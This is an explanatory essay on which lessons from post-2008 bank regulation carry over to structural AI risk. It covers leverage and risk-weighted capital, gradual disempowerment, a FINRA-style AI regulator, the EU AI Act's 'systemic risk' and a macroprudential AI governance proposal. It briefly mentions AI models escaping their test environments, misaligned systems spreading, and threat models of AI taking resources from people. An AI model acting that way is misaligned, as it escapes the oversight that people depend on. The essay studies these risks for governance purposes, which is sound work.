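# Financial systemic risk and structural AI risk: which regulatory lessons transfer

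## Financial systemic risk and structural AI risk

Systemic risk in finance is the risk that failures spread until the financial system stops serving the economy. Firms can no longer borrow, and people with no stake in any bank lose their jobs. Structural AI risk is the risk of harm from how artificial intelligence (AI) changes incentives and institutions, rather than from a single accident or misuse. In both cases, everyone can act sensibly and the combined result can still be bad. After the 2008 crisis, regulators built working tools for banks around that idea, and several authors now propose similar tools for AI. Whether these tools would work for AI depends first on how harm arises in each field.

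In *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) examine a different question, whether AI could itself destabilise banks and markets. One danger they examine is that firms using similar models end up with similar exposures.

### One bank, then many

A bank funds its loans and securities mostly with deposits and borrowing, and partly with its owners' money. The owners' money is the bank's capital, which absorbs losses first. Suppose a bank has assets of 100, with 95 funded by depositors and lenders and 5 by the owners. Its leverage ratio, which is capital divided by total exposures (roughly, total assets), is 5%. If the assets lose 5% of their value, the capital is gone, and any further loss falls on the depositors, the lenders or whoever insures the deposits.

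Some real firms had a smaller margin for losses than that. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, the official US inquiry into the crisis, found that by 2007 the five major American investment banks had, by one measure, as much as 40 dollars of assets for each dollar of capital. Slate's *Hock Around the Clock* quotes the commission's statement that a fall of less than 3% in asset values could wipe out such a firm.

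A smaller loss can do damage in another way, by leading the bank to shed assets. Suppose the bank loses 2, which leaves it with assets of 98 and capital of 3. Its capital ratio is now about 3%, and its regulator wants it back at 5%. The bank can raise 2 of new capital, or it can keep its capital at 3 and shed another 38 of assets, leaving 60. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2011), in *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, work through the same arithmetic for a bank with capital of 6. They point out that a regulator who cares only about this one bank has no reason to prefer either option, since both make the bank safe again.

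That indifference is reasonable when one bank is in trouble, because other banks can buy its assets and take over its lending, but not when many banks shrink together. Suppose a second bank has the same balance sheet and no bad loans, but holds the securities that the first bank is selling. If the sales push prices down far enough to take 2 off its assets, it is in the same position the first bank was in, and may also have to shed 38. Economists call this a fire sale, and it also affects borrowers. Hanson and colleagues explain that if a distressed security offers a return of 20%, a bank with money to place has little reason to make a new loan for much less. Credit therefore becomes more expensive for ordinary firms, and they cut investment and jobs.

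Banks have two reasons not to protect themselves. Once a bank is in serious trouble, much of the value of any new capital goes to its existing creditors, so its shareholders would rather shrink the bank than raise capital. In good times, short-term debt is cheap, and a bank that takes on more of it keeps the saving but does not pay for the damage that its later fire sale would do to others holding the same assets. GAO, the US Congress's audit office, reviewed the research and found that fire sales may have contributed to the 2008 crisis, but that other theories could account for some of the price falls and no single theory was likely to explain everything.

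### From single firms to the system

Before 2008, supervisors mostly looked at banks one at a time, an approach economists call microprudential. They assumed that the system is stable as long as every institution in it is sound. Crockett (2000) disputed this assumption in *Marrying the micro- and macro-prudential dimensions of financial stability*, written while he was general manager of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves the world's central banks. He observed that a bank protects itself by tightening its lending standards in a recession, but if all banks do this, the recession deepens and more of their loans go bad.

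Crockett suggested thinking of the financial system as a portfolio, with the banks as its securities. A supervisor of single firms checks each security, but the economy is affected by the performance of the whole portfolio, which depends heavily on whether the securities lose value together. A hundred banks can each pass inspection while all holding the same mortgage bonds. He also argued that risk grows during booms and only becomes visible in recessions, while the usual indicators look best near the peak.

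The crisis made this the mainstream view, and macroprudential regulation spread: rules aimed at the stability of the whole financial system, not at the soundness of one firm. Some emerging economies had used such rules well before, according to IMF-FSB-BIS's *Elements of Effective Macroprudential Policies* (2016), a joint paper by three international financial bodies. It separates the build-up of vulnerability over time from the vulnerability that comes, at any given moment, from links between firms and from exposures they share. The main tools are these:

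- Capital requirements set a minimum for owners' funding, measured against total exposures or against risk-weighted assets, which count safer assets for less.
- The countercyclical capital buffer is extra capital that banks build up in credit booms and may use in downturns.
- Surcharges require more capital from the banks whose failure would do the most damage. Claudio Borio, a BIS economist, states the principle behind them: set the requirement by what each institution contributes to systemic risk.
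- Liquidity rules make banks hold enough cash-like assets and stable funding to get through a period when lenders pull out.
- Stress tests estimate whether banks' capital would survive a severe hypothetical recession.
- Resolution plans describe how the authorities could wind down a failing bank without bringing others down with it.

Behind these stands a much older backstop, the lender of last resort, a central bank that lends to solvent institutions when nobody else will.

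The American stress tests of spring 2009 show the change of thinking in practice. Regulators gave each bank that needed more capital a target in dollars, $33.5 billion in the case of Bank of America. Hanson, Kashyap and Stein (2010), in the first draft of *A Macroprudential Approach to Financial Regulation*, single out the use of dollar targets. A dollar target requires a bank to raise new capital, whereas it could restore a capital ratio by cutting its lending, which would make a slump worse.

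### Accidents, misuse and structure

In *Thinking About Risks From AI*, Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) made the corresponding shift for AI, from the single failure to the surrounding system. Analysts at the time sorted AI risks into accidents and misuse. In an accident, a system behaves in a way nobody intended, as when a self-driving car misreads the road. In misuse, a person uses AI to do harm, for instance by faking a video to disrupt politics. Zwetsloot and Dafoe objected that both categories direct attention to the last step in a chain of causes. They proposed also asking how a technology shapes the situation in which people make choices.

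Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railways before the First World War. According to one prominent interpretation, which historians still dispute, interlocking timetables forced governments into fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation, which helped widen the war. The trains ran as designed, and nobody misused them. Zwetsloot and Dafoe add that, with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what triggered the slide.

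Structural pressures also shape how people build AI. In 2018, one of Uber's self-driving cars was involved in a fatal crash even though it had detected the victim early enough to stop. Commentators first blamed the vision system, but engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look worse than its competitors. At the time, a new chief executive was reportedly thinking of cutting the unit. More or better engineers might have helped, but they would have faced the same pressure.

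The Uber case is also an accident in the ordinary sense, which has caused some confusion. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a forum essay co-written by Jess Whittlestone, treats structure mainly as a perspective that also applies to accidents and misuse. On that view, it makes little sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural. The narrower category of structural risks is still useful, despite its blurred boundaries, because it identifies cases where there is nothing for better engineering or tougher penalties to fix.

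### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment belongs in the narrower category. It is the form of structural AI risk in which people lose influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the idea in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in contrast to the more familiar story of a sudden AI takeover. They call a system "aligned" to the degree that it gives people what they want, and apply the term to markets and governments as well as software. Their argument has six steps.

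1. Large societal systems shape the future, and at present they serve human preferences fairly well, though nothing guarantees that they always will.
2. People keep these systems aligned in two ways: explicitly, by voting or choosing what to buy, and implicitly, because the systems cannot run without human labour and thought.
3. As AI replaces that labour and thought, both kinds of influence weaken, and the systems may drift away from what people want.
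4. Where a system already rewards outcomes that are bad for people, AI may chase those rewards more effectively than people did.
5. The systems depend on one another, so drift in one can worsen drift in the others.
6. If several drift far enough, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes, and in the extreme case cannot keep themselves alive.

The argument depends mostly on its second step. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of US output, and pay for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. Shops sell what people want because people have money, and most people have money because somebody needs their work. Governments also depend on people to pay taxes and to serve as soldiers and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues note that states that live on oil revenue need their citizens less and tend to answer to them less, and they fear that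 AI could put other states in the same position. In culture, ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. An idea that AI systems can produce and spread would no longer face that limit.

All of this can happen through delegation alone, even if no AI system seeks power. Delegation means handing an AI system a task or decision that people used to carry out. A firm that keeps close human oversight may fall behind one that gives it up, and governments face the same pressure from rival states.

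Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people keep their wealth and may grow richer, but their share of economic influence shrinks. Growth and apparent prosperity may hide the change. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks rich, for example because AI-run activity outbids them for land and energy. On the first outcome, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that humanity could stay numerous and prosperous and still be permanently disempowered, but only if it had little influence and no realistic way to regain it.

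Kulveit and colleagues explain why the economy, culture and the state might not keep one another in check. If AI takes over most paid work, the government could tax the profits and pay every citizen an income. This would restore household budgets, but it would move the problem from the economy to the state, because citizens would depend for their living on a government that no longer needs them for revenue. If the state protects people from harmful AI-made culture, it gains power over what they read and believe. Giving citizens more direct control over the state makes it more vulnerable to changes in the culture. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the proceeds on lobbying and advertising.

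The whole argument rests on incentives and historical analogy. Kulveit and colleagues propose indicators of human influence, but they have no measurements over time showing that the drift is under way.

### Objections

One criticism is that if wages disappear, the income goes by default to the owners of capital, who are human. The essay *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a self-described rough post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research, makes this argument. It adds that even if AI systems earned wages, competition might drive those wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax the rest. Since few people own much capital, the essay considers extreme concentration of power among humans the likelier result. It offers a guess that the disempowerment of all humans, with AI technically aligned, is about a tenth as likely as either that concentration or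 a catastrophe from misaligned AI. It also argues that a gradual harm leaves time to understand it and respond.

The distinction may matter little to people without capital, who lose influence either way. It matters more for policy, because a small group of human owners can still change course if it wants to. The meaning of "aligned" also matters here, because an AI system that does exactly what its developer asks can still help the developer win a race that leaves most people worse off.

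Another reply, made in *How to Count AIs* (2026), a legal paper on liability for AI agents, is that humans will keep the power to vote and to regulate AI. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this is enough, because elections can continue while politicians rely on AI to advise them on which laws to pass, to draft those laws, and even to tell them what the law is. In the formal model of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026), institutions protect people only while the sum of the AI's dependence on humans and its losses from conflict exceeds the share of resources that humans need. Laws that still bind after that point would also protect people, but whether they bind would depend on who enforces them. The model assumes an AI that pursues resources held by humans, which the gradual scenario does not require.

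Jedlička (2026) argues more broadly, in *Why do we need social singularity?*, that Kulveit and colleagues allow only for feedback that makes the risk worse, so that society moves towards catastrophe with hardly any opposition. Past reactions to new technology suggest there would be more. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm labourers did the same in the 1830s, and American screenwriters demanded protective rules on AI in 2023. He expects organised camps for and against AI, and different paths in the United States, China and the European Union. His "social singularity" is the point at which reactions to the expected arrival of advanced AI grow strong enough to redirect its development, possibly before the technology arrives.

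The criticism that the story is too smooth is fair, but the charge of one-sided feedback goes somewhat too far, because Kulveit and colleagues do discuss regulation, taxes and cultural norms as countermeasures. They expect measures that limit AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because countries that hold back may fall behind those that do not. The uneven adoption Jedlička describes could therefore slow the drift or speed it up. His precedents are also mixed, since he accepts that the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He does not say when each of his mechanisms would be decisive, and he acknowledges that some paths may still end in disempowerment.

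### A crash and a drift

A financial crisis is a highly visible cascade in which banks fail, lending dries up and output falls. Crockett cited estimates that the direct costs alone had exceeded 10% of national output in more than a dozen banking crises over 15 years. The build-up is slow and good economic conditions hide it, so a credit boom resembles gradual disempowerment more than a crash does. But when the boom ends and prices fall, the losses show which firms had borrowed too much and which of them held the same assets.

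Expectations also affect the two risks differently. Jedlička contrasts bank runs, in which depositors who believe their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money, with advanced AI, where fear may provoke resistance that prevents the feared outcome. But people have to notice something worth resisting. In relative disempowerment, output grows, public services may improve and households may be better off than before, and there may be no particular day when the losses come to light.

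## Proposals to govern AI the way finance is governed

Most people who want to govern AI like finance have in mind sudden dangers, such as cyberattacks and escaped models, rather than a slow loss of human influence. Some want an institution like those that oversee banks or brokers, others want to apply the lessons of the 2008 financial crisis, and one recent proposal adapts the bank rules themselves to AI.

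### A stability board for AI

An early proposal came from the political scientist Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, who then ran the AI company Inflection and now heads Microsoft AI. *The AI power paradox* (Bremmer and Suleyman, 2023) called for "technoprudentialism", which means identifying and reducing the risks AI poses to global stability without choking off innovation. They modeled this on the macroprudential work of bodies such as the International Monetary Fund and the Financial Stability Board, where central banks, finance ministries and regulators from many countries meet.

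"The AI Power Paradox" proposes at least three new arrangements. A scientific panel like the UN's climate panel would establish the facts, and the United States and China would agree on something like arms control to stop dangerous systems from spreading. A Geotechnology Stability Board, modeled on the Financial Stability Board, would look for weaknesses, coordinate national authorities in a crisis and deal directly with the largest AI companies. If somebody uploaded an extremely dangerous open model, the board could take it down or direct national authorities to do so. The Financial Stability Board has no comparable power, because its members agree on standards and each country then decides whether to put them into law.

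Bremmer and Suleyman borrow a type of institution from finance. They propose no ratios or buffers, and they think AI needs a framework built from scratch. Eurasia Group's *Technoprudentialism* (2023), a one-page brief from Bremmer's consultancy, adds that such governance would sit "above" geopolitics, as financial stability largely does because everyone recognises it as a public good. This is hard to reconcile with Bremmer and Suleyman's essay, which describes China and the United States as treating AI as a contest only one of them can win.

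### A self-regulator on the FINRA model

The proposal with the most political support draws on the regulation of brokers, not banks. In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for the most capable AI models in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He modeled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that American brokerage firms fund and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) supervises. Companies would at first volunteer their models for testing up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved effective, models would have to pass them to be released in the United States. Kahn (2026) reports in *A FINRA for AI?* that Microsoft's chief executive endorsed the proposal and that Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke favorably of it. The Trump administration drafted an executive order to create such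 a body, but the effort stalled, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*.

FINRA polices how brokers behave, firm by firm, and is not responsible for stopping trouble from spreading through the financial system. A body that tests AI models one at a time would be microprudential in the same way. Hassabis does allow that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading companies if the danger became serious enough, which would be a field-wide measure.

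Critics doubt that a regulator will be strict with the firms that fund it. Kahn cites an analysis by the consultancy SLCG of FINRA's first year with the power to label high-risk brokers as "restricted". FINRA labelled none, although SLCG thought at least 13 should have been. *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* (Council on Foreign Relations, 2026) compares the arrangement to credit ratings before 2008, when the companies that issued securities paid the agencies that rated them.

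The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, raised a different objection in 2026, that a private regulator tends not to stay private. When Congress set up the system in 1934, stock exchanges largely governed themselves, and the SEC's chairman soon afterwards compared the government's role to a shotgun kept behind the door. Self-regulation left gaps, and in 1975 Congress gave the SEC much more power over the exchanges' rules and disciplinary decisions. The same could happen with AI, because a body that can keep a product off the market holds something close to state power. American courts let private bodies hold such power only under government supervision, and an appeals court has already found that FINRA probably cannot expel a member by a fast-track procedure before the SEC reviews the case. But close supervision brings back the delays that self-regulation was supposed to avoid. The Cato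 essay therefore recommends several small evaluation bodies for fields such as cybersecurity and biology, each under the federal agency with expertise in its field. The government would keep the power to block or punish companies.

The constitutional argument applies only to the United States. Splitting oversight by field also has a drawback that Crockett described for banks. Every supervisor can be satisfied with its own part while the whole gets worse. None of these bodies would be responsible for overseeing a gradual transfer of work and decisions to AI, because it is neither a cybersecurity problem nor a biological one. The Cato essay does give a federal centre the job of keeping the agencies informed, but only about technical progress and thresholds for testing.

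### Lessons from 2008

Paech and Cohen (2026), in *Regulatory governance of the digital economy*, are less interested in copying an institution than in avoiding old mistakes. Their working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, covers online platforms as well as AI. It draws on eighteen case studies from the financial crisis and from the later rise of digital finance. From these they derive six challenges:

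- supervisors know less than the firms they supervise
- systemic risk is hard to recognise
- rules have to adapt as the industry changes
- the timing of intervention matters, because early or late action sets a path that is hard to leave
- regulation has to be effective in practice
- countries have to coordinate

Philipp Paech, who teaches financial law at the London School of Economics, writes that before 2008, firms outside the banking rules did some $60 trillion of bank-like business, almost entirely out of regulators' sight. Bremmer and Suleyman want AI governance to have no gaps, a standard that finance has never met. In *Governing the Digital Economy Demands a Post-Financial-Crisis Scale of Commitment*, Paech concludes that regulators must impose reporting duties so that they can see risks in advance. He also wants them to have the authority to act on a forecast before any harm occurs,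 and to treat activities with the same risks alike, whatever companies call them.

Another of his lessons is to prepare for emergencies in advance. American authorities improvised when the investment banks Bear Stearns and Lehman Brothers failed in 2008, and the results were chaotic. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, they followed procedures they had prepared, and the process was comparatively orderly, though their guarantee of all the bank's deposits also helped.

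Paech thinks the digital economy is harder to regulate than finance. After 2008, financial supervisors at least agreed that they wanted stability. Governments that regulate digital companies disagree about privacy, competition and free expression, and no technical standard can settle those disagreements. The same difficulty applies to gradual disempowerment, perhaps more strongly. Hardly anybody defends bank failures, but many people want AI to take over work, and they would dispute how much human influence a country should keep.

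He concludes that the reforms after 2008 worked, where they did, because governments paid for data systems and skilled supervisors, and he expects digital regulation to cost at least as much. The case studies support this conclusion as a warning about neglect, but they are weaker evidence about remedies because they show what regulators changed in finance, not whether the same changes would work on AI.

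### "Systemic risk" in EU law

The EU's AI Act borrows a term from finance, placing extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models "with systemic risk". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, argue that the term lost much of its meaning in the move. In finance, a standard definition is the risk that an entire system breaks down, as opposed to its individual parts. The AI Act attaches the risk to one kind of part, the most capable models. To count as systemic under the Act, a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale to the products that rely on the model. The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used enough computing power.

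Hacker and colleagues object that models far from the frontier can do widespread harm, as when people use older image generators to make fake nude pictures. A model can also lose its systemic status because better models appear, even if people still use it exactly as before. The reference to the market is also a problem because discrimination or false information on a large scale may damage a society without much visible effect on trade. Hacker and colleagues would prefer to read "market" broadly, so that it includes the fundamental rights on which the EU market rests.

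They accept limiting the heaviest duties to certain companies, since a legislator may want to spare small firms or draw a clear line. But they object that the AI Act presents this choice as a fact about where systemic risk comes from. They think the EU's earlier Digital Services Act is better on this point because it selects online platforms by reach, with a threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU.

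They suggest looking for systemic risk at four levels instead of using the AI Act's definition. The levels are one model that everyone relies on, several models that fail together, models inside large platforms, and models inside institutions such as the police. This approach is closer to structural AI risk, because dependence on a model doesn't necessarily rise with its abilities. If every town hall in a country used the same mediocre model to decide benefit claims, the country would be heavily exposed, but the model could still fall outside the legal definition.

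### Six bank rules and their AI counterparts

*Macro-Prudential AI Governance* (Mehta, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for applying financial regulation to AI. Pranav Mehta, a researcher in the MATS programme, presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. The paper starts from the distinction between micro- and macroprudential rules. Existing AI safety policies mostly test single models or releases. Few tools address risks that build up across several companies, for example when a trick that defeats one company's safeguards also works on its competitors' models.

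Mehta's system has two layers. In the first, anyone who finds a danger, whether company staff, outside testers or government evaluators, reports it to a public coordinator. The coordinator ranks the reports by severity and sends each to a group of specialists who have already planned a response, such as isolating a network or withdrawing access to a model.

The second layer scores each model and imposes tighter controls on those with worse scores. One score estimates how much damage the model could do, and another records how consistently it behaves under attack. A third counts the hours experts have spent trying to break it, weighted by the testers' independence and their access to the model. With Mehta's illustrative weights, 100 hours by fully independent testers count as 100 if they can examine the model's inner workings, but as 20 if they can only send it questions. A model with few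 weighted hours faces stricter controls because less is known about it.

These scores stand in for the first of six mechanisms that Mehta takes from Basel III, the international bank rules that followed the 2008 crisis.

| Mechanism in finance | AI counterpart | Precedent in AI, according to Mehta |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-weighted capital buffers | More testing and independent audit for riskier deployments | None in full |
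| Stricter rules for systemically important banks | Stricter rules for systemically important AI institutions | The EU's category of models with systemic risk |
| Countercyclical buffers | Controls that tighten when capabilities surge and relax in calmer periods | None |
| Public disclosure by banks | Mandatory publication of computing use, safety tests and incidents | Partial, in EU duties and voluntary company reports |
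| Resolution plans ("living wills") | Plans for retiring a model or shutting it down in an emergency | Partial, in earlier company pledges to pause |
| Technical expertise at central banks | A public AI unit with its own machine-learning experts | Government AI institutes in Britain, the US and the EU |

Some items in the left-hand column are not strictly part of Basel III. Resolution plans, for instance, come from the Financial Stability Board and national laws. The two mechanisms with no real precedent in the right-hand column are also the two that depend most on measuring something and setting a level for it.

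Mehta restricts the proposal to models that AI companies use internally, for research, testing and their own production work. This is reasonable because companies often run their most capable models internally before anyone else sees them, when few laws apply. But the proposal addresses only part of structural AI risk. It covers the race between companies, which is structural in Zwetsloot and Dafoe's sense, but not the dependence of employers, courts and households on AI products that work as intended. Mehta suggests extending the system to released products later, but it would still mainly score models. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people can lose influence even if every model is safe by such a score.

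### The limits Mehta concedes

Mehta acknowledges two differences that weaken the comparison. A bank's assets always equal its debts plus its capital, so an auditor who has verified two of these figures can calculate the third. No such identity holds for AI capability, which makes any "AI capital" harder to verify. A bank's supervisor can also watch its lenders, who charge more interest or stop lending when the bank starts to look weak. AI companies have no group of counterparties that continually reprices the danger they pose.

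AI capabilities also change over weeks or quarters, while credit cycles take years. Mehta therefore proposes measuring trends over shorter periods and allowing controls to be tightened as soon as a system fails a safety test. If capital buffers fail, a central bank can flood the financial system with money, but Mehta knows of no equivalent backstop once a misaligned AI system has spread, and the proposal makes no similar adjustment for this.

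Together, these concessions suggest an objection that Mehta states in full. Ratios, tiers and buffers might look rigorous when applied to AI but give false assurance if the conditions that make them work in finance are missing. Critics of the AI Act have made a similar charge, which Hacker and colleagues report has been called "risk theatre".

Mehta replies that the proposal transfers the function of the bank rules, not their form, and that the scores are provisional measurements that pilot exercises would calibrate or refute. In these exercises, teams would act out cases such as a theft by an insider, and record how fast the coordinator sorts the reports and how long the intruder remains active. The exercises would fairly test the reporting layer. They would provide much less evidence about the buffers, because a quick response to a staged theft is no evidence that a given amount of testing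 is enough to prevent a real failure. The reply also omits that the function still depends on certain facts being true, even if its form changes.

### When a difference matters

Most differences between banks and AI have no bearing on regulation. A difference matters for regulatory design only if a tool depends on a fact about banks that isn't true of AI. To apply this test, a regulator has to separate the facts the tool depends on from those that are incidental to how it works.

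Mehta's coordinator watches for the same failure at several AI companies, much as bank supervisors look for banks with the same exposures. Losses spread between banks through debts and falling asset prices, whereas one AI company's model does not fail because another company has stopped paying its bills. This difference does not weaken the case for a coordinator, because a failure at one AI company can still warn of failures at others that share its model designs, training data, cloud providers or software tools. The coordinator also needs companies to report failures and needs to recognise when two reports describe the same problem, but neither depends on debts between companies. Like banks, AI companies may well hide embarrassing failures.

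Financial regulators can use records of past crises to choose an early-warning threshold, the level of an indicator at which rules tighten. Suppose the records include 40 banking crises. A low threshold would have given warning of 36 of them, with many false alarms, and a higher one would have given warning of only 24, with few false alarms. The regulator can choose between them by deciding whether missed crises or false alarms are worse. For gradual disempowerment, the records contain no crises, so thresholds can be compared only by their false alarms, and the best threshold by that measure is one so high that it never triggers.

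This difference makes the method unworkable here, because it needs a record that includes crises. *Managing Systemic Risks in Tech*, published by the business school INSEAD's INSEAD Knowledge when AI regulation was in its infancy, gave a more general warning that finance can draw on data from past crises, while copies of its risk gauges could miss crucial dangers in AI. That warning now applies to some dangers more than others. Companies have since recorded cases of models escaping their test environments, so regulators may eventually have a track record to use in setting a threshold for that danger. A regulator worried about gradual disempowerment can still set a threshold, but has to justify it on other grounds. A disclosure rule can work without a record of crises, as long as companies have something to disclose.

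Some differences between finance and AI matter only when they are large. Liquidity rules require large banks to be able to survive 30 days of financial stress, which gives governments time to coordinate. INSEAD Knowledge suggests that a serious AI crisis would need a response within one day. Officials could prepare for that shorter deadline with faster procedures. But the tool would not work if the damage were done before anyone could meet, because it depends on people having time to decide.

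## Capital as a common unit in banking

Capital requirements, surcharges, countercyclical buffers and stress tests all rely on capital, which serves four separate functions. A regulator who wants AI versions of these tools first has to know what those functions are.

### Four jobs

Regulators can compare a bank's risk with the capital it holds to absorb losses. *Capital Ratios as Predictors of Bank Failure* (Estrella, Park and Peristiani, 2000) describes a capital ratio as a bank's capital divided by a proxy for its risk, which can be as crude as total assets. A bigger or riskier bank therefore needs more capital to reach the same ratio.

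Capital can also be added up across firms because it is an amount of money. If ten banks each need 2 more in capital, the system needs 20, and a regulator can ask whether investors or the government could supply that much. But the total can overstate the losses that banks can absorb. Suppose two banks with capital of 5 each sell 2 of new shares to each other. Each now reports capital of 7, but no outside money has come in, and together they can still absorb losses of only 10. The Basel Committee, a group of bank supervisors from the main industrial countries, discussed this danger in the first international agreement on bank capital, *International Convergence of Capital Measurement and Capital Standards* (1988). It rejected swaps designed to inflate capital, but let national supervisors decide whether banks could count other holdings of one another's shares.

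A regulator can also vary how much capital it requires. Under American rules that date from 1991, a bank needs a leverage ratio of 5% to count as well capitalised, and supervisors have to shut down one that falls below 2%. Estrella and colleagues calculated failure rates for 1989 to 1993 that suggest why such thresholds are useful. Among banks with a leverage ratio between 2% and 3%, 28% failed within a year, compared with just under 5% of those between 4% and 5%, and 0.3% of those between 6% and 7%. Part of this pattern arises because banks lose capital as they fail, so it does not prove that an extra percentage point of capital would have saved them.

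Finally, capital absorbs losses, which matters most for a comparison with AI. It can cover a loss from bad loans, fraud or a lawsuit, even if no regulator had thought of that danger. Mehta's weighted testing hours also give regulators a quantity they can measure and require more of, and testing may prevent some failures. But if a model causes damage after 1,000 hours of expert testing, the testing provides no money to cover it.

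Even in banking, the label "capital" does not guarantee that money will be available to absorb losses. The 1988 agreement let banks count a limited amount of long-term debt whose holders take losses only if the bank is liquidated. During the 2008 crisis, investors lost confidence in capital other than shareholders' equity, and Basel III then centered its core definition of capital on common shares.

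### The same capital, two verdicts

The bank from the earlier example, with assets of 100 and capital of 5, has a leverage ratio of 5% whatever it owns, but its risk-weighted ratio depends on which assets it holds. The 1988 agreement used weights of 0, 10, 20, 50 and 100%. Bonds issued by the governments of rich countries generally had a weight of 0, home mortgages 50% and loans to companies 100%. Banks had to hold capital of at least 8% of the weighted total. The table applies these weights to two banks that differ only in what they own.

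| | Weight | Mortgage bank | Business bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government bonds | 0% | 20 | 10 |
| Home mortgages | 50% | 60 | 10 |
| Business loans | 100% | 20 | 80 |
| Total assets | | 100 | 100 |
| Risk-weighted assets | | 50 | 85 |
| Capital | | 5 | 5 |
| Leverage ratio | | 5% | 5% |
| Risk-weighted ratio | | 10% | 5.9% |

The mortgage bank passes easily. The business bank needs capital of 6.8, so it must raise another 1.8 or shrink. The Basel Committee preferred risk weights to a plain leverage ratio partly because risk weights do not deter banks from holding safe assets. Under a leverage ratio, a government bond requires as much capital as a risky loan of the same size but usually earns less.

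But the test is reliable only if the weights reflect the risks. The Committee gave mortgages a weight of 50% because they had a very low record of loss in most countries. Suppose that house prices collapse and mortgages lose 10% of their value. The mortgage bank loses 6 and is insolvent, while the business bank, which had failed the test, loses 1 and still has capital of 4. The weights affected how much capital the regulator required, not how much either bank could lose, and the requirement for the mortgage bank was too low.

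### From five weights to millions of parameters

Critics of the 1988 weights thought them too blunt, and regulators responded by letting banks measure more of their own risk. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012), a speech by two Bank of England officials, describes how far this went. The original agreement was 30 pages long, and a bank could work out its ratio with pen and paper. From 1996, banks could use their own models to set capital against trading losses. Basel II, the revised agreement of 2004, extended this to loans. A bank estimated how likely each class of borrower was to default and how much of the loan it would then lose, and calculated the risk weight from these estimates.

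Haldane and Madouros roughly estimate that a large bank needed thousands, perhaps tens of thousands, of parameters for its loans, and several million once its trading models were included. A typical credit model drew on 20 to 30 years of data, which is barely one crisis cycle. Outsiders could hardly check the results. Haldane and Madouros cite a Barclays Capital survey in which more than half of investors did not understand or trust banks' risk weights.

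Basel II deliberately offered lower capital charges to banks that adopted models, to reward better risk management. This also rewarded low estimates of risk. Suppose the business bank's model halves the risk weight on its business loans, from 100% to 50%. Its risk-weighted assets fall from 85 to 45 and its capital ratio rises from 5.9% to 11.1%, even though it has raised no capital and its loans are no safer.

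Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, found that German banks did something like this. Supervisors approved the banks' models one portfolio at a time, so a bank could have some loans under its own models while others were still under the standard rules. Vig told the IMFS, a research institute in Frankfurt, that reported default probabilities and risk weights were significantly lower for the portfolios that banks had already moved to their own models.

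The loans turned out worse than the models predicted, so greater accuracy does not explain the lower estimates. In an earlier version of the study, an ECB working paper, actual default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points higher than the banks' estimates. Loans made under the models also defaulted more often than loans made under the standard rules. Banks charged more interest on the loans made under the models, so they apparently knew about risks that they did not report to the regulator. Behn and colleagues add that the banks with the most to gain underreported the most.

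### Which ratio predicted the failures

If banks can skew the risk weights, a ratio without weights might be a better guide. Haldane and Madouros tested this on about 100 of the world's largest banks, all with assets above $100 billion at the end of 2006. They counted a bank as failed if it later went into resolution or needed government intervention, and 37 did. They then compared the ratios the banks had reported before the crisis.

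The risk-weighted ratios of the banks that failed and those that survived did not differ by a statistically significant amount. The failed banks' leverage ratios were on average 1.2 percentage points lower, a gap that was significant at the 1% level. That is a big difference, since large banks often have leverage ratios in single figures. When Haldane and Madouros put both ratios into one regression, only the leverage ratio was significant. The estimate implies that each additional percentage point of leverage ratio was associated with about 30% lower odds of failure. The result held when they controlled for each country's economic growth, credit and current account.

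The gap was wider in a smaller sample of 45 banks. The simplest measure, the stock-market value of a bank's equity divided by its unweighted assets, had about ten times the explanatory power of the official risk-weighted ratio. Haldane and Madouros also calculated that a large bank would have needed a leverage ratio above 7% to be safe from failure in that crisis, whereas Basel III had set the minimum at 3%.

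This is strong evidence against the weights as they stood in 2006, but it comes from one crisis and 37 failures. No international rule limited the leverage ratio at the time, so many banks had little reason to manage it. However, a leverage limit treats the mortgage bank and the business bank the same, and business loans usually earn more, so a bank close to the limit has a reason to take more risk for each unit of assets. Haldane and Madouros acknowledge this objection as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes less reliable once people are judged by it.

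Their own results for smaller banks may be an example. Of about 8,500 insured American banks, most of them small, 442 failed after 2007. In this sample the ranking was reversed, and the risk-weighted ratio predicted failure while the leverage ratio did not. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations. American banks already had to meet a leverage requirement, which may have pushed some of them towards riskier assets whose risk only the weighted ratio would reflect. Or risk weights may work better for simple banks, which would fit the speech's wider argument that complex rules do badly when data are scarce.

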